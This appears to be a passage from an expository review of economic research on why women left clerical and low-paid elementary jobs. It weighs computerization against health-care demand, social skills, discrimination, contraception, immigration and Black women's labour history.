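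This makes it harder to treat demand for services and automation as competing explanations. In the model, graduates' pay rises because technology makes skilled workers more productive, and computers are an obvious example. Some of the demand for child care may therefore be an indirect effect of the computers that replaced typists. But the simple automation account does not fit all the evidence. About a third of the growth in the lowest-paid jobs in these household-type services was in occupations that count as routine, which should have shrunk under that account.

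### Nurses and health aides

Demand for health care is easier to separate from technology, because an ageing population needs more care regardless of computerization. Cortés and colleagues suggest that this demand explains why registered nurses and health aides grew as a share of women's employment far more than the routine content of their work predicts.

Comparing nurses and aides is informative because the two jobs are so different. Nurses need a professional qualification and are well paid, whereas aides need little formal training and earn much less. More patients would raise employment in both jobs. More women with degrees could explain the growth of nursing but not of aides' work, and falling barriers explain neither, because both jobs had always been open to women.

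The gap between actual and predicted growth is a residual, so it includes the effects of everything the routine index leaves out. The abstract part of the index measures mathematics and the planning and direction of activities, while the manual part measures eye, hand and foot coordination. Neither part measures a nurse's skill at calming a frightened patient. Some of the unexpected growth in nursing could therefore reflect demand for social skills in general rather than for medical care.

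Cortés and colleagues also controlled for the growth of health care when they compared local labour markets, using the share of residents aged 65 and over as a proxy. Their main results held, so local ageing does not account for women's faster move into professional work in places where more jobs were routine. But hospitals were hiring almost everywhere, so comparing places cannot show how much health care added to women's employment nationally.

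According to AIBM, the share of employed American women aged 25 to 54 who were healthcare practitioners, such as nurses, doctors and therapists, rose from 5 percent in 1968 to 12 percent in 2024. If the number of employed women in this age group doubled over that period, these occupations supplied about 19 percent of the additional jobs held by women. If the number quadrupled, they supplied about 14 percent. Health care's total contribution was larger, because these figures exclude aides, as well as the receptionists and cleaners who work in hospitals and clinics.

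Women also took a growing share of these jobs. Men's share of healthcare practitioners fell from 37 to 23 percent, and their share of education jobs, including librarians, fell from 40 to 26 percent. By 2024, nursing was the most common job for women in more states than any other job, and in West Virginia and South Dakota about one in ten employed women was a registered nurse.

The 7-point gain among healthcare practitioners is less than half the 16-point fall in office work over the same years. Management gained slightly more than 7 points, and an ageing population has little to do with that growth. Demand for health care probably explains most of the growth in nursing and care, but it leaves much of women's move into skilled work unexplained.

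### Demand for social skills

Managers, lawyers and nurses spend much of the day dealing with other people. Deming (2015) argues that skilled jobs that are hard to automate increasingly require social skills, because dealing with people relies on tacit knowledge, such as how to tell when a colleague is annoyed.

Cortés and colleagues summarise a 2021 study by Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu that links this demand to women's progress in high-paying occupations. Women became increasingly likely, relative to men, to work in these occupations, mainly because they took a larger share of the jobs in each one, and much less because the occupations where they already worked grew faster. Social skills also became more important in high-paying occupations than elsewhere, and occupations where these skills became more important tended to employ a larger share of women.

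Economists disagree about why demand for social skills grew. In the model by Cortés and colleagues, computers caused the growth. The alternative explanation is that it came with the growth of services, where workers often deal face to face with customers, patients or pupils.

The timing at least partly supports the alternative explanation. *The Nature of Technological Change 1960-2016* finds that American workers were already moving into occupations that rely on social skills between 1959 and 1983, mostly before offices had personal computers. They also moved into occupations that rely on analytical skills in that period, but between 1995 and 2017 they moved only into the social ones. The study by Autor, Levy and Murnane found no clear link between computers and interactive work among women, which also fits the alternative explanation.

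The local evidence favours computers as an explanation, because jobs that combine social and mathematical skills gained most in places that started with more routine work. A general expansion of health care and schooling would not produce that pattern unless it was also strongest in those places. Computers probably added to demand that was already growing, though none of these studies measures how much.

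The link between social skills and women's share of an occupation also does not show that employers wanted women for those skills. A law firm might have hired more women because its work depended more on handling clients, or because it had stopped turning women away, and both changes happened in the same decades.

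## Norms, discrimination and family constraints

Some women became secretaries because employers would not hire them for the jobs they had trained to do. Sandra Day O'Connor, later the first woman on the US Supreme Court, finished third in her class at Stanford Law School in 1952 and could find work only as a legal secretary. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* (Hsieh, Hurst and colleagues, 2019) uses her case to illustrate the barriers that kept women out of skilled work. When such barriers fall, women can leave clerical jobs even if office technology stays the same.

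### Ways out of the office without new technology

Employers can start hiring women for jobs they used to reserve for men, but this helps only women with the right training, so colleges and professional schools matter as much as employers. Harvard, Princeton and Yale discriminated against female applicants until the late 1960s, and a woman rejected by every law school at 22 could not apply to be a lawyer at 40. When schools start admitting women, the effect on jobs grows over decades as each new class graduates.

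How long a woman expects to work affects which training is worthwhile for her. Suppose a degree costs $60,000 in fees and lost pay, then adds $10,000 a year to earnings. She would lose $10,000 if she worked for five years afterwards and gain $340,000 if she worked for forty. Goldin (2006), in *The Quiet Revolution that Transformed Women's Employment, Education, and Family*, adds that women who expect to work on and off choose jobs in which time away does them little harm. Typing was such a job, because a typist could return after several years still having most of her skill.

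Control over the timing of births makes long training less risky. A medical student who becomes pregnant may have to give up her course after years of study, whereas a secretary can start earning at 18. Cheaper substitutes for housework, such as nurseries and ready meals, also make it easier for mothers to take jobs with long or irregular hours.

Lower barriers, however, reduce clerical work only if they give women access to better jobs. Goldin dates the changes in household technology that affected women's work to the 1920s–1940s, when offices were hiring more women. Clerical jobs had already grown from 6 percent of women's non-farm employment in 1900 to 23 percent in 1930. Many school districts and some clerical employers had marriage bars, rules that made women leave when they married. Employers dropped almost all of these after the early 1940s, which allowed more wives to stay in office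 jobs.

### Career expectations and the pill

American girls' expectations about paid work changed very quickly. Goldin compared two national surveys that asked young women whether they expected to be in paid work at 35. In 1968, about a third of white women in their late teens said yes, close to the share of their mothers' generation who worked at 35. By the late 1970s, more than 80 percent said yes, and about 75 percent of that generation did work at 35.

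Among girls aged 14 to 18 in 1968, 33 percent of those who expected to be in paid work at 35 eventually graduated from college, compared with 19 percent of those who expected to be at home. Some girls may have expected to work because they already planned to get a degree, so this gap does not measure the effect of expectations alone.

Goldin finds that women's age at marriage, college graduation and entry to professional schools all began to change around 1970. Then, in the early 1970s, women moved from teaching, nursing, library work and social work into law, medicine, university teaching and management. These changes came too early for the personal computer to have caused them. But the jobs that women left in Goldin's account were mostly graduate jobs, so it explains why later generations moved from teaching into law better than it explains why fewer of them became typists.

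The contraceptive pill is one explanation for the speed of the change. US regulators approved it in 1960, but many unmarried women could not get it until states lowered the age of majority or allowed minors to get contraception without parental consent, mostly in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Goldin and Katz (*The Power of the Pill*, 2002) used these legal changes as a natural experiment, comparing college graduates born in the same year in states with different laws and controlling for lasting differences between states.

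A law that gave women access by 18 reduced the share who married before 23 by about 2 percentage points, and access by 17 reduced it by about 3. The share fell by 8.7 points between women born in the 1940s and those born in the early 1950s, so the laws could account for a quarter to just over a third of the decline.

For careers, Goldin and Katz relied on a weaker, national comparison between successive generations. The share of college-educated women aged 30 to 49 who were lawyers, doctors, dentists or vets rose by 1.7 percentage points between 1970 and 1990, and Goldin and Katz attribute 1.2 to 1.6 points of this to the pill. But the generations that got the pill also benefited from new anti-discrimination laws and a revived women's movement, and a national comparison cannot easily separate these influences. When Goldin and Katz applied their measure based on state laws to a wider group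 of professional jobs, excluding teaching and nursing, they found no clear effect.

Myers (2017), in *The Power of Abortion Policy*, disputes even the results for marriage. Her comparisons between states do not support the view that access to the pill substantially changed when women formed families, but suggest that access to abortion did. Either way, greater control over births could have helped women enter long professional training. The direct effect on clerical work must have been small, since law and medicine took in less than 2% of college-educated women over those twenty years.

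### Inferring barriers from jobs and pay

Hsieh and colleagues tried to measure all the barriers together, including those missing from surveys. They used US census data from 1960 to 2010 on people aged 25 to 54 in 66 occupations, and counted work at home as another occupation. In their model, each person is better at some occupations than others and chooses the one with the best combination of pay and satisfaction.

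Women face two kinds of barrier in the model. Discrimination at work takes away a fraction d of their pay, while obstacles to training raise its cost by a fraction h. These obstacles include biased admissions, but also parents and teachers who encourage only boys. The combined barrier in an occupation is

b = (1 + h)^η / (1 − d)

where η measures how much spending on education adds to skill. If there are no barriers, b is 1. Hsieh and colleagues calculate b from the jobs and pay of young workers:

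women's share / men's share = b^(−θ) × (women's pay / men's pay)^(−θ(1 − η))

The shares are the percentages of white women and white men who work in the occupation. θ is larger when a person's talents for different occupations are more alike. The main version sets θ at 2 and η at 0.103, and assumes that women and men have the same average talent for each occupation.

Suppose women are one twenty-fifth as likely as men to be lawyers, and female lawyers earn 70 percent of what male lawyers earn. The formula gives a barrier of about 6.9. If women later become half as likely as men to be lawyers and earn 80 percent as much, the barrier falls to about 1.7. In 1960, white women were 24 times as likely as men to be secretaries. If female secretaries also earned 70 percent as much as male ones, the barrier would be about 0.3. A value below 1 means women had an advantage in the job, or society steered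 them towards it.

The formula includes pay to separate barriers from preferences. If women had stayed out of law because they disliked it, law firms would have had to pay extra to attract them, and the pay gap between women and men would have been smaller in law than in secretarial work. In 1980, young white women were 64 times as likely as young white men to be secretaries and a quarter as likely to be lawyers, yet the pay gaps in the two occupations were almost identical. Across all occupations, the pay gap was not clearly linked to how rarely women did the job.

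In the model, a profession that is hard for women to enter because of discrimination need not have an unusually large pay gap. The barrier lowers what a woman of given talent earns, but it also keeps out all except the most talented women, which raises women's average pay in the profession by exactly enough to offset the loss.

### What the model attributes to barriers

Hsieh and colleagues estimate that the average barrier facing white women fell from about 7 in 1960 to about 3 in 2010, with the largest reductions in highly skilled occupations. They attribute almost all the convergence between white women's and white men's occupations to falling barriers, and find that differences in how much the two groups liked particular occupations hardly changed. They also infer that women came to like paid work more relative to work at home, but this change better explains why more women had jobs than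 which jobs they had.

One study followed generations of women over time to separate the effects of employer discrimination from those of poor access to training. Discrimination should affect women of every age at once, while poor access to training should affect a generation for the rest of its career. White women's starting pay rose relative to men's from one generation to the next, but the gap changed in much the same way as each generation aged. This suggests that poor access to training was the more important barrier.

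In the main version of the study by Hsieh and colleagues, falling barriers for women and black men account for about 42 percent of the growth in market output per person between 1960 and 2010. The fall in training barriers alone accounts for 36 percent of that growth, and the fall in discrimination at work for 8 percent. Across their different versions, they put the total at between 20 and 40 percent.

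These percentages do not measure how much of women's move out of clerical work barriers explain. A secretary's daughter who becomes a surgeon adds far more to output than one who becomes an office manager, but either choice means one fewer secretary.

### Objections to the inference

The split between barriers and preferences depends on why people choose their jobs. If they choose entirely by taste and would be equally good at everything, the inference reverses, so pay gaps reflect barriers and the low share of women in law reflects a dislike of law. Under this assumption, falling barriers account for only 5.6 percent of growth, although barriers and changing preferences together still account for about 20 percent.

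Hsieh and colleagues estimate that about 22 percent of people choose their occupation by taste, and on that estimate changes in barriers explain 37 percent of growth. But they estimated the 22 percent from young white men's jobs and pay, and had to assume that changes in men's tastes were unrelated to changes in technology. Women whose parents and teachers had steered them towards typing may have chosen differently from these men. Taste and barriers are also hard to separate if a girl dislikes law because everyone around her thinks it unsuitable.

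In the lecture slides *Discrimination and Misallocation, ‘A Roy-Fréchet’ Approach*, Autor (2026) objects that the two effects on pay exactly cancel because of the mathematical form the model gives to talent. With another form, pay gaps would contain some information about barriers. He also notes that the study does not directly measure ability or skill, although assumptions about them "drive the entire exercise". He still accepts the more general point that a pay gap is an unreliable measure of discrimination.

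Hsieh and colleagues' most important assumption is that women's average talent for each occupation, relative to men's, stayed the same over fifty years. They say they cannot proceed without it. In support, they cite tests that the US armed forces use to assess recruits, on which young women and men had similar scores in both 1979 and 1997. Their result also changes little when they assume that women faced no barriers in physically demanding jobs, or that every difference remaining in 2010 reflected talent.

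Those checks do not account for technology that changes which talents matter. If computers made social skills more valuable in management, and women have more of those skills, women would have become better suited to management without any barrier falling. This change would appear in the calculation as a lower barrier.

The model may also misread clerical work, because it assumes that technology changes each occupation equally for women and men, and measures that change mainly from young white men's jobs. If software replaced the typing that women did but not the office work that men did, the model would attribute the resulting difference to barriers or preferences. The model is therefore better evidence that barriers to skilled work fell than that computers had little effect on clerical work.

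### Did the change come too early?

The IMF comparison starts in 1994, and many barriers had already fallen by then. The table gives several American measures. The segregation figures come from earlier research cited in *Integrating occupations* (Roos and Stevens, 2018), and the law student figures come from Goldin and Katz and from Goldin. The attitude figures are approximate and come from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion.

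| Measure | Before the mid-1990s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational segregation index | 60.8 in 1950, 48.4 in 1990 | 46.6 in 2000 |
| Women among first-year law students | 10% in 1970, 36% in 1980 | About half in the early 2000s |
| People who agree that men should achieve outside the home while women look after it | About two-thirds in 1977, a third in 1994 | Just over a quarter in 2016 |

In the study by Hsieh and colleagues, the average barrier facing white women also fell mostly before 1990. Francine Blau, Peter Brummund and Albert Liu found the same slowdown in *Trends in Occupational Segregation by Gender 1970–2009* (2013), which adjusts for changes in occupation codes. Their segregation index fell fastest in the 1970s and by only about 1 point in the 2000s.

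If norms and discrimination affect women's jobs immediately, they explain much less of the shift after 1994 than of the shift before it. American offices lost most of their clerical jobs after 2000, when attitudes and segregation were changing slowly, so computers explain the timing better.

The segregation index is not an independent measure of norms, though, because clerical decline itself lowers it. Blau, Brummund and Liu, in a page of their study that Autor reproduces, list the shrinking of female office jobs among the most important changes in the job mix that reduced segregation in every decade. If computers removed half of all secretarial jobs and the women found work in mixed occupations, segregation would fall even if no employer had become fairer.

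Alternatively, barriers may have fallen early, but the effect, like that of rising education, took decades to reach the whole workforce as younger generations replaced older ones. Blau, Brummund and Liu support this reading, finding that occupational segregation fell largely because new generations of women entered different occupations from those of older women, although in the 1970s and 1980s it also fell within generations.

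How far this delay could matter depends on the ages of the women in each dataset. Goldin dates the change in expectations to women born in the late 1940s. The IMF surveys include people up to 65, so their first round covers many women who grew up before the change. The New York Fed figures for 2000 to 2019 cover only ages 25 to 54, and nearly all of those women were born after 1945.

Expectations kept rising until the late 1970s, so the older half of the group in 2000 might still have been more attached to office work than the younger half. But clerical work's share fell from about 22 to 16 percent, and generational replacement could explain the whole fall only if about 28 percent of the older half had been clerks, compared with 16 percent of the younger half. That gap of about 12 points is much larger than the 2-point gap between women over and under 40 in the IMF's figures for the 2010s.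 Delayed effects could therefore explain a fair amount of the IMF comparison but probably little of the American decline after 2000.

The timing may also differ outside the United States. Until 1973, for example, Ireland required women to leave civil service jobs when they married. In countries where barriers fell later, more of the effect of removing them would come after 1994, and American data cannot show how much.

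Professional work fits the slower reading better than clerical work does. Roos and Stevens compared 448 American occupations in 2000 and 2013–2014 and found that women were still entering professions that men had dominated:

| Occupation | Women in 2000 (%) | Women in 2013–2014 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vets | 40 | 55 |
| Dentists | 18 | 28 |
| Physicians and surgeons | 27 | 35 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 31 | 36 |
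| Typists and word processors | 92 | 86 |
| Data entry keyers | 82 | 77 |
| File clerks | 80 | 74 |

Women's share rose by at least 4 points in 62 occupations and fell by at least 4 points in 61. These changes nearly cancelled out across all occupations, so the average barely moved even though many occupations changed.

Women's share of typing and filing jobs fell because they left at a higher rate than men did. The barriers account predicts this, because women had new opportunities that men had always had. But Roos and Stevens found that people in the occupations that became more male were more likely to be black, Hispanic, foreign-born or poor. Some men may have taken office jobs because factories had closed, which would lower women's share even if women's prospects had not improved.

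Lower barriers also do not easily explain the differences by education. Blau, Brummund and Liu found that segregation fell most among college graduates and changed very little among women and men who had not finished high school. Yet the chance of holding an office job fell mostly among women without degrees, so lower barriers probably reduced clerical work mainly through women who went to college.

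### What attitude indices can and cannot show

In *The Effects of Sexism on American Women*, Kerwin Charles, Jonathan Guryan and Jessica Pan used General Social Survey questions about women's abilities and proper roles to build an index of sexism for each state. They compared women who lived in the same state but were born in different ones. Women born in more sexist states had lower pay and were less likely to work, which suggests that norms learned early in life persist after women move away. Sexism where women lived as adults also lowered their pay and employment.

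Henrik Kleven built a similar index of progressive attitudes in *The Geography of Child Penalties and Gender Norms* (2022). A child penalty is the fall in women's employment or earnings, relative to men's, after they have children. The penalties were smaller in states and periods with more progressive attitudes.

Cortés and colleagues added attitude measures of this kind to their equations for local labour markets, and the automation estimates hardly changed. This makes it less likely that those estimates actually reflect attitudes changing faster in states with more routine work. Attitudes could still have had a substantial effect on women's jobs.

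For example, suppose changing attitudes reduce clerical work by 3 points in every state, while computers reduce it by another 2 points only in states with many routine jobs. Comparing the states gives an automation effect of 2 points, whether or not the equation includes attitudes. Attitudes had the larger effect, but they don't distort the comparison because they changed equally everywhere. Controlling for attitudes therefore tests whether their effect is being confused with that of automation, but not which effect is larger.

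Automation may have changed attitudes by giving more people female colleagues in professional jobs. But the estimates stayed stable when attitudes were controlled for, which suggests that this control removed little of automation's effect.

### Children and the jobs that stayed divided

Children still affect women's careers much more than men's. According to Goldin, the share of married American women with a baby under one who were in the labour force rose from 20 percent in 1973 to 62 percent in 2000, so mothers had become much less likely to leave work altogether. Kleven found that child penalties in the United States fell substantially over five decades, but almost all of the decline came before the 1990s. Work and motherhood becoming easier to combine could therefore plausibly explain women's progress before the period covered by the IMF comparison, but it is a weak explanation for changes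 during that period.

In *The Child Penalty Atlas* (2025), Kleven, Camille Landais and Gabriel Leite-Mariante estimated child penalties in 134 countries and found that, as countries grow richer, children become the main source of the gap between women's and men's employment. These estimates cover whether mothers work, not which occupations they choose, but they still matter for clerical work. A mother who needs predictable hours may stay in an office job she could otherwise leave, or may miss the years when her colleagues become managers.

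Management remained mostly male. According to Roos and Stevens, women's share of chief executives and legislators rose only from 20 to 25 percent between 2000 and 2013–2014, and their share of general and operations managers from 27 to 31 percent. Their share of administrative services manager jobs, which experienced office workers might hope to reach, fell from 40 to 35 percent. Children are one likely reason for women's slow progress, but these figures don't distinguish the effect of having children from that of discrimination in promotion.

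Men rarely entered the professions that women dominated. Teaching, nursing, social work and library work did not become noticeably more male after 2000. Men's share of registered nurses did rise over a longer period, but only from 2.7 percent in 1970 to 9.6 percent in 2011. Care and teaching therefore remained more open, by custom if not by law, to women leaving school or changing jobs than to most men.

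Skilled manual work remained largely closed to women. Roos and Stevens found that only six of the 32 blue-collar occupations whose sex balance changed noticeably became more female. Hsieh and colleagues found that the barrier facing women in construction was still high in 2010, though part of it could reflect differences in physical strength. This helps explain why women without degrees who could not find office work more often went into service jobs or stopped working.

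## Elementary and low-paid service jobs

Many American women who would once have found office work became cleaners, care workers or kitchen staff instead. It is therefore surprising that the 2019 IMF paper describes women as moving away from elementary jobs, which include cleaning and helping in kitchens.

### Did women's share in elementary jobs fall?

The IMF and ILO figures do not establish that the percentage of employed women in elementary jobs fell in any individual country. That would require each country's percentage at the start and end of the period, measured under the same version of ISCO. The IMF studies give this percentage only for the 2010s. The ILO (2016) reports that women held nearly half of all elementary jobs in developed economies, more than their share of total employment, but this figure is also for a single date.

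The IMF's figure for the 2010s also looks low beside American data. Childers's *Digitalization, Automation, and Older Black Women* reports that 2.4 percent of women aged 40 and over worked as maids and housekeepers in 2014–2016 and 1.5 percent as janitors and building cleaners, a total of 3.9 percent. The IMF sample puts only 1.5 percent of women aged 40 to 65 in elementary jobs of any kind. The United States may differ from a 30-country average, but the gap adds to the suspicion that the skills surveys missed many cleaners. One possible reason is that the surveys tested people in each country's own languages, and many cleaners are immigrants.

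European evidence does not suggest that women generally left low-paid work. *Feminization, ageing and occupational change in Europe in the last 25 years* (Mariscal-de-Gante, Palencia-Esteban and colleagues, 2023) compares the mid- to late 1990s with 2019 in Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the Czech Republic. It treats each combination of occupation and industry as a job, ranks the jobs by average pay and divides employment into thirds. Women's employment grew most in the lowest-paid third, followed by the highest-paid. In every country except Germany and the Czech Republic, women came to outnumber men in the lowest-paid third or widened their existing lead.

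The study ranked jobs separately at each date, which avoids relying on consistent ISCO codes over time. But this means the lowest third always contains about a third of all employment, so the result shows that women filled more of the low-paid jobs, not that low-paid work grew. That third also includes shop and care work, so elementary jobs could have shrunk within it.

In Spain and Italy, part of the change came from a shift in which women worked. Few women there had jobs in 1995, and those who did tended to come from better-off families and earn relatively good pay. As more women entered work, they took jobs at every level, including the lowest. The share of working women in low-paid jobs can therefore rise without anyone leaving a better job.

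Education protected women less from low-paid work than one would expect if it explained their move out of elementary jobs. Mariscal-de-Gante and colleagues found that graduates' chance of having a low-paid job rose in every country studied except Germany and Sweden. The increase was 2.3 times as large for women as for men in Italy and 3.2 times as large in Spain.

According to Eurofound's *30 million jobs added to EU labour market over past 30 years*, the best-paid fifth of jobs accounted for all net employment growth in the EU between 2019 and 2024. These data are too recent to support a claim about 1994 to 2016.

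### Elementary jobs in American statistics

American studies of tasks have no elementary group. They divide the same jobs roughly as follows:

| Elementary jobs in ISCO | Closest American jobs | Group in the study by Cortes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaners and helpers | Maids, building cleaners, private household workers | Non-routine manual |
| Food preparation assistants | Kitchen helpers, dishwashers | Non-routine manual |
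| Labourers in factories, building and transport | Hand packers, freight handlers, building labourers | Routine manual |
| Farm labourers | Farm workers | Left out |

Routine manual work shrank between 1989 and 2014, while non-routine manual work grew, and elementary jobs include both kinds. The share of women working in elementary jobs could have fallen because factories needed fewer packers, even while hotels hired more cleaners.

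The growth of non-routine manual work also does not prove that cleaning grew, because the category includes care assistants, cooks and security guards as well as cleaners. In Childers's figures, 7 percent of employed women aged 40 and over were nursing or home health aides, personal care aides, childcare workers or cooks, nearly twice the percentage who were cleaners.

The evidence on low-paid service work as a whole is much clearer. Women under 50 with a high-school diploma or some college became 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to do non-routine manual work between 1989 and 2014. Cortes and colleagues also calculated that the share of the population in such work would have risen by 0.6 percentage points instead of 2.7 if the groups most affected by the loss of routine jobs, men as well as women, had kept their 1989 chances of holding each type of job. Most of the growth in low-paid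 service work therefore came from these groups.

### Why computers did not replace cleaners

A hotel cleaner has to spot an earring in a heap of sheets, work around a guest's luggage and decide whether a stain needs scrubbing. Nobody can write down all the rules for these tasks, so the task model of Autor, Levy and Murnane gives no reason to expect ordinary computers to replace her.

Yet Brussevich and colleagues, in the 2018 IMF note, put nearly 40 percent of elementary workers at high risk of automation. Their estimates start from Frey and Osborne's scores, which are forecasts about later machines. Cortes and Pan (2019) report in *Gender occupational segregation and automation* that, according to several studies, the routine index probably understates how many jobs current and future machines could take over. Even if it does, a forecast made in the 2010s can't show why women left elementary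 jobs before then.

The IMF estimates also cover only what is technically possible, regardless of cost. Brussevich and colleagues cite a McKinsey comparison in which a bookkeeper's work takes more skill than a cook's but costs much less to automate. A firm can install accounting software on many computers for little more than the price of the licences, but every kitchen would need a machine that can chop, lift and clean up. Cooks and cleaners also earn little, so an employer saves less by replacing them.

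Machines such as dishwashers and floor scrubbers made some of this work quicker, letting one person do what once took two. None of these studies measures how many cleaning or kitchen jobs such equipment eliminated between 1994 and 2016, but machines are unlikely to have replaced workers on a large scale, because American service employment grew.

Automation is a more plausible explanation for job losses among factory labourers. Cortés and colleagues cite research by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that robots reduced the employed share of the American population. Industrial robots can move parts and pack boxes, which are elementary tasks under ISCO. The number of women who lost elementary jobs this way is unknown.

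### How computers could create low-paid service jobs

Computers may have increased low-paid service work by replacing people in routine jobs. David Autor and David Dorn make this argument in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013). In their model, computers can replace people in the routine work of producing goods, but not in services such as cleaning and restaurant work. As computers become cheaper, firms need fewer routine workers to produce the same goods, and workers without the education for professional work look for service jobs instead.

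Whether there are enough service jobs for routine workers replaced by computers depends on what people buy when goods get cheaper. If people buy many more goods and fewer services, for example by watching a new television at home instead of eating out, demand for restaurant workers falls. If they buy more of both, employers need more service staff. Autor and Dorn show that workers move into services if computers can replace routine workers more easily than goods can replace services.

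Their evidence comes from American commuting zones between 1980 and 2005. In zones that started with more routine work, more workers without a college education moved into service jobs. Pay at the bottom and top of the scale also grew relative to the middle. If displaced workers had crowded into an unchanged number of service jobs, pay at the bottom should have fallen behind, so this suggests that demand for services grew too.

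Cortes and colleagues extended this model to measure the effect of computers, adding the option of not working. This option weakens the move into services. When some people stop working, fewer remain in routine jobs, so routine pay falls less and fewer of the others have a reason to switch. The mechanism is plausible, but its size is uncertain because the simplest version of their model reproduced only a small part of the actual shift towards manual jobs.

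Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa, in *Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets* (2013), link the growth of low-skill service jobs to spending by high earners. A lawyer who can earn $200 an hour has a strong reason to pay someone $20 an hour to clean her house. As skilled workers' pay rises, they buy more time-saving services, and people with little education provide most of these. Mazzolari and Ragusa estimate that this may explain about a third of the growth in low-skill service employment among Americans without a college education in the 1990s.

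This account, in which high earners' spending creates cleaning jobs, does not depend on why high earners became richer. Computers may have raised the pay of lawyers and managers, but so may trade or changes in taxes and in how pay is set. Any rise in cleaning jobs from this spending is therefore an effect of automation only to the extent that automation raised high earners' pay.

Women's entry into paid work can also increase this demand. Mariscal-de-Gante and colleagues cite Rachel Dwyer's argument that women's entry supplies both workers and customers for paid care. Employed women in most countries with data now spend less time on unpaid work, and the ILO lists women's greater ability to pay for domestic help among the reasons. In the United States, their unpaid work fell by 19 minutes a day between 2003 and 2010. Smaller families and better appliances could explain part of the fall.

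### Service work in places with more routine jobs

If these accounts are right, women's service work should have grown most where there were many routine jobs to lose, because professional work also grew fastest there. But Cortés and colleagues estimate that where one zone's routine share was 9 points higher than another's, women's service work fell by 0.9 points a decade relative to the other zone.

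The estimate points to slower growth in the more routine zone, not necessarily a decline. In the average zone, the share of women in service jobs rose by about 0.9 points a decade. If one zone's routine share was as far above average as the other's was below it, the estimate implies a rise of about 0.5 points a decade in the more routine zone and 1.3 points in the other. Service work could therefore grow nationally for reasons that had little to do with routine jobs, such as ageing or rising incomes.

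The conflict with Autor and Dorn may come partly from what each study measured. Autor and Dorn looked at service jobs as a share of the work done by people without a college education. Cortés and colleagues used a share of all women aged 25 to 64, including graduates and women without jobs. An invented example shows how the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| Women in one zone | At first | Ten years later |
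|---|---|---|
| All women | 100 | 100 |
| Women without degrees who have jobs | 60 | 48 |
| Of these, women in service jobs | 12 | 11 |
| Service share of working women without degrees | 20% | 23% |
| Service share of all women | 12% | 11% |

Some women got degrees and others stopped working, so fewer were left to take service jobs. Both changes were more common in zones with more routine jobs. Among women without degrees who still had jobs, however, service work became more common.

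Another reason may be that the service group includes some routine jobs. In 1980, about 28 percent of service work was in the most routine third of occupations. Computers or simpler machines could have reduced the number of those jobs while care work expanded.

The estimate also depends on the controls. Without them, the relative fall in the more routine zone is about 0.35 points a decade instead of 0.9. One control is the foreign-born share of the population without a college education, a proxy for the price of domestic help. If routine zones attracted immigrants because their high earners wanted cleaners and nannies, this control would remove part of the effect that Autor and Dorn describe. Nobody has shown how much of the disagreement each of these reasons explains, so it is unclear from the local evidence whether automation pushed women into service work.

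### Immigration and outsourcing

Immigration could move locally born women out of elementary jobs even while the number of those jobs grew. For example, a country might have 100 employed women, all locally born, of whom 5 are cleaners. Twenty years later, 2 of 100 locally born women are cleaners, but 10 immigrant women have joined the workforce and 6 of them are cleaners. The share of cleaners has fallen from 5 to 2 percent among locally born women but risen from 5 to about 7 percent among all employed women. A survey that missed most immigrants would show a clear move out of elementary work.

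Research on wages and tasks gives this some support. Reviewing the literature, Mariscal-de-Gante and colleagues report that immigrants tend to specialise in manual work, while less-skilled local workers move towards jobs that depend more on communication. They also report that large inflows of migrants seem to have made it easier for low-paid jobs to expand, and suggest this is one reason Spain and Britain differed from countries with more growth in high-paid jobs. These findings mostly combine women and men, so they do not show how many local women left cleaning.

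Immigration can also help other women into better-paid work. Research by Patricia Cortés and Jessica Pan, which Cortés and colleagues cite, found that low-skilled immigrants made it easier for American families to pay for housework and child care, and that women then moved into occupations that reward long hours. On this evidence, immigration also added to the supply of low-paid household work.

Immigration does not seem to explain why women's service work grew more slowly in routine zones. When Cortés and colleagues included people born abroad or in other states, the estimate for women hardly changed, from −0.098 to −0.095. This means that immigrant women missing from the main sample had not taken a large number of extra service jobs in those zones.

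Outsourcing is a weak explanation for a fall in elementary work. A hospital cleaner whose job passes to a contractor is still counted as a cleaner in the occupational figures. The contractor may expect each cleaner to clean more rooms, and if it then needs fewer cleaners, the elementary share falls slightly. Sending work abroad could have removed packing and other factory jobs, but hotel cleaning has to be done on site. Direct evidence is lacking on how outsourcing changed the number of women in elementary jobs between 1994 and 2016.

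### Black women's move out of domestic and farm work

The best-known American move out of elementary jobs happened before office computers. In 1940, according to Childers, more than three-quarters of Black women with jobs worked in private households or as farm labourers, most of them with little choice. Black women were also far more likely than white women to have paid work. As early as 1890, 39.7 percent of non-white women, most of them Black, were in the labour force, compared with 16.3 percent of white women.

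According to Childers, Black women moved into a wider range of occupations after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned large employers from discriminating by race or sex. Some entered the professions, and many became clerks because office jobs paid relatively well and usually required no college education. This fits the barriers account much better than the automation account, because the law opened jobs that many of these women were already qualified to do.

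After 1940, farm machinery also reduced the need for field labour, and wartime industry and migration to northern cities gave Black women other work. A comparison of jobs before and after 1964 cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the law.

Clerical work therefore gave Black women a way out of elementary jobs before women began leaving clerical work itself. A decline in office hiring could affect them differently from white women, whose daughters were more likely to have degrees. In 2014–2016, 7.3 percent of employed Black women aged 40 and over were nursing or home health aides, three times the percentage among all women of that age. Another 3.8 percent were secretaries or administrative assistants, compared with 5.6 percent of all women.

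Among Black women aged 40 and over who worked full-time all year, the median secretary or administrative assistant earned $38,567, the median health aide $27,403 and the median maid or housekeeper $20,999. A woman who became an aide because she could not find office work would typically have earned about $11,000 a year less than a secretary.
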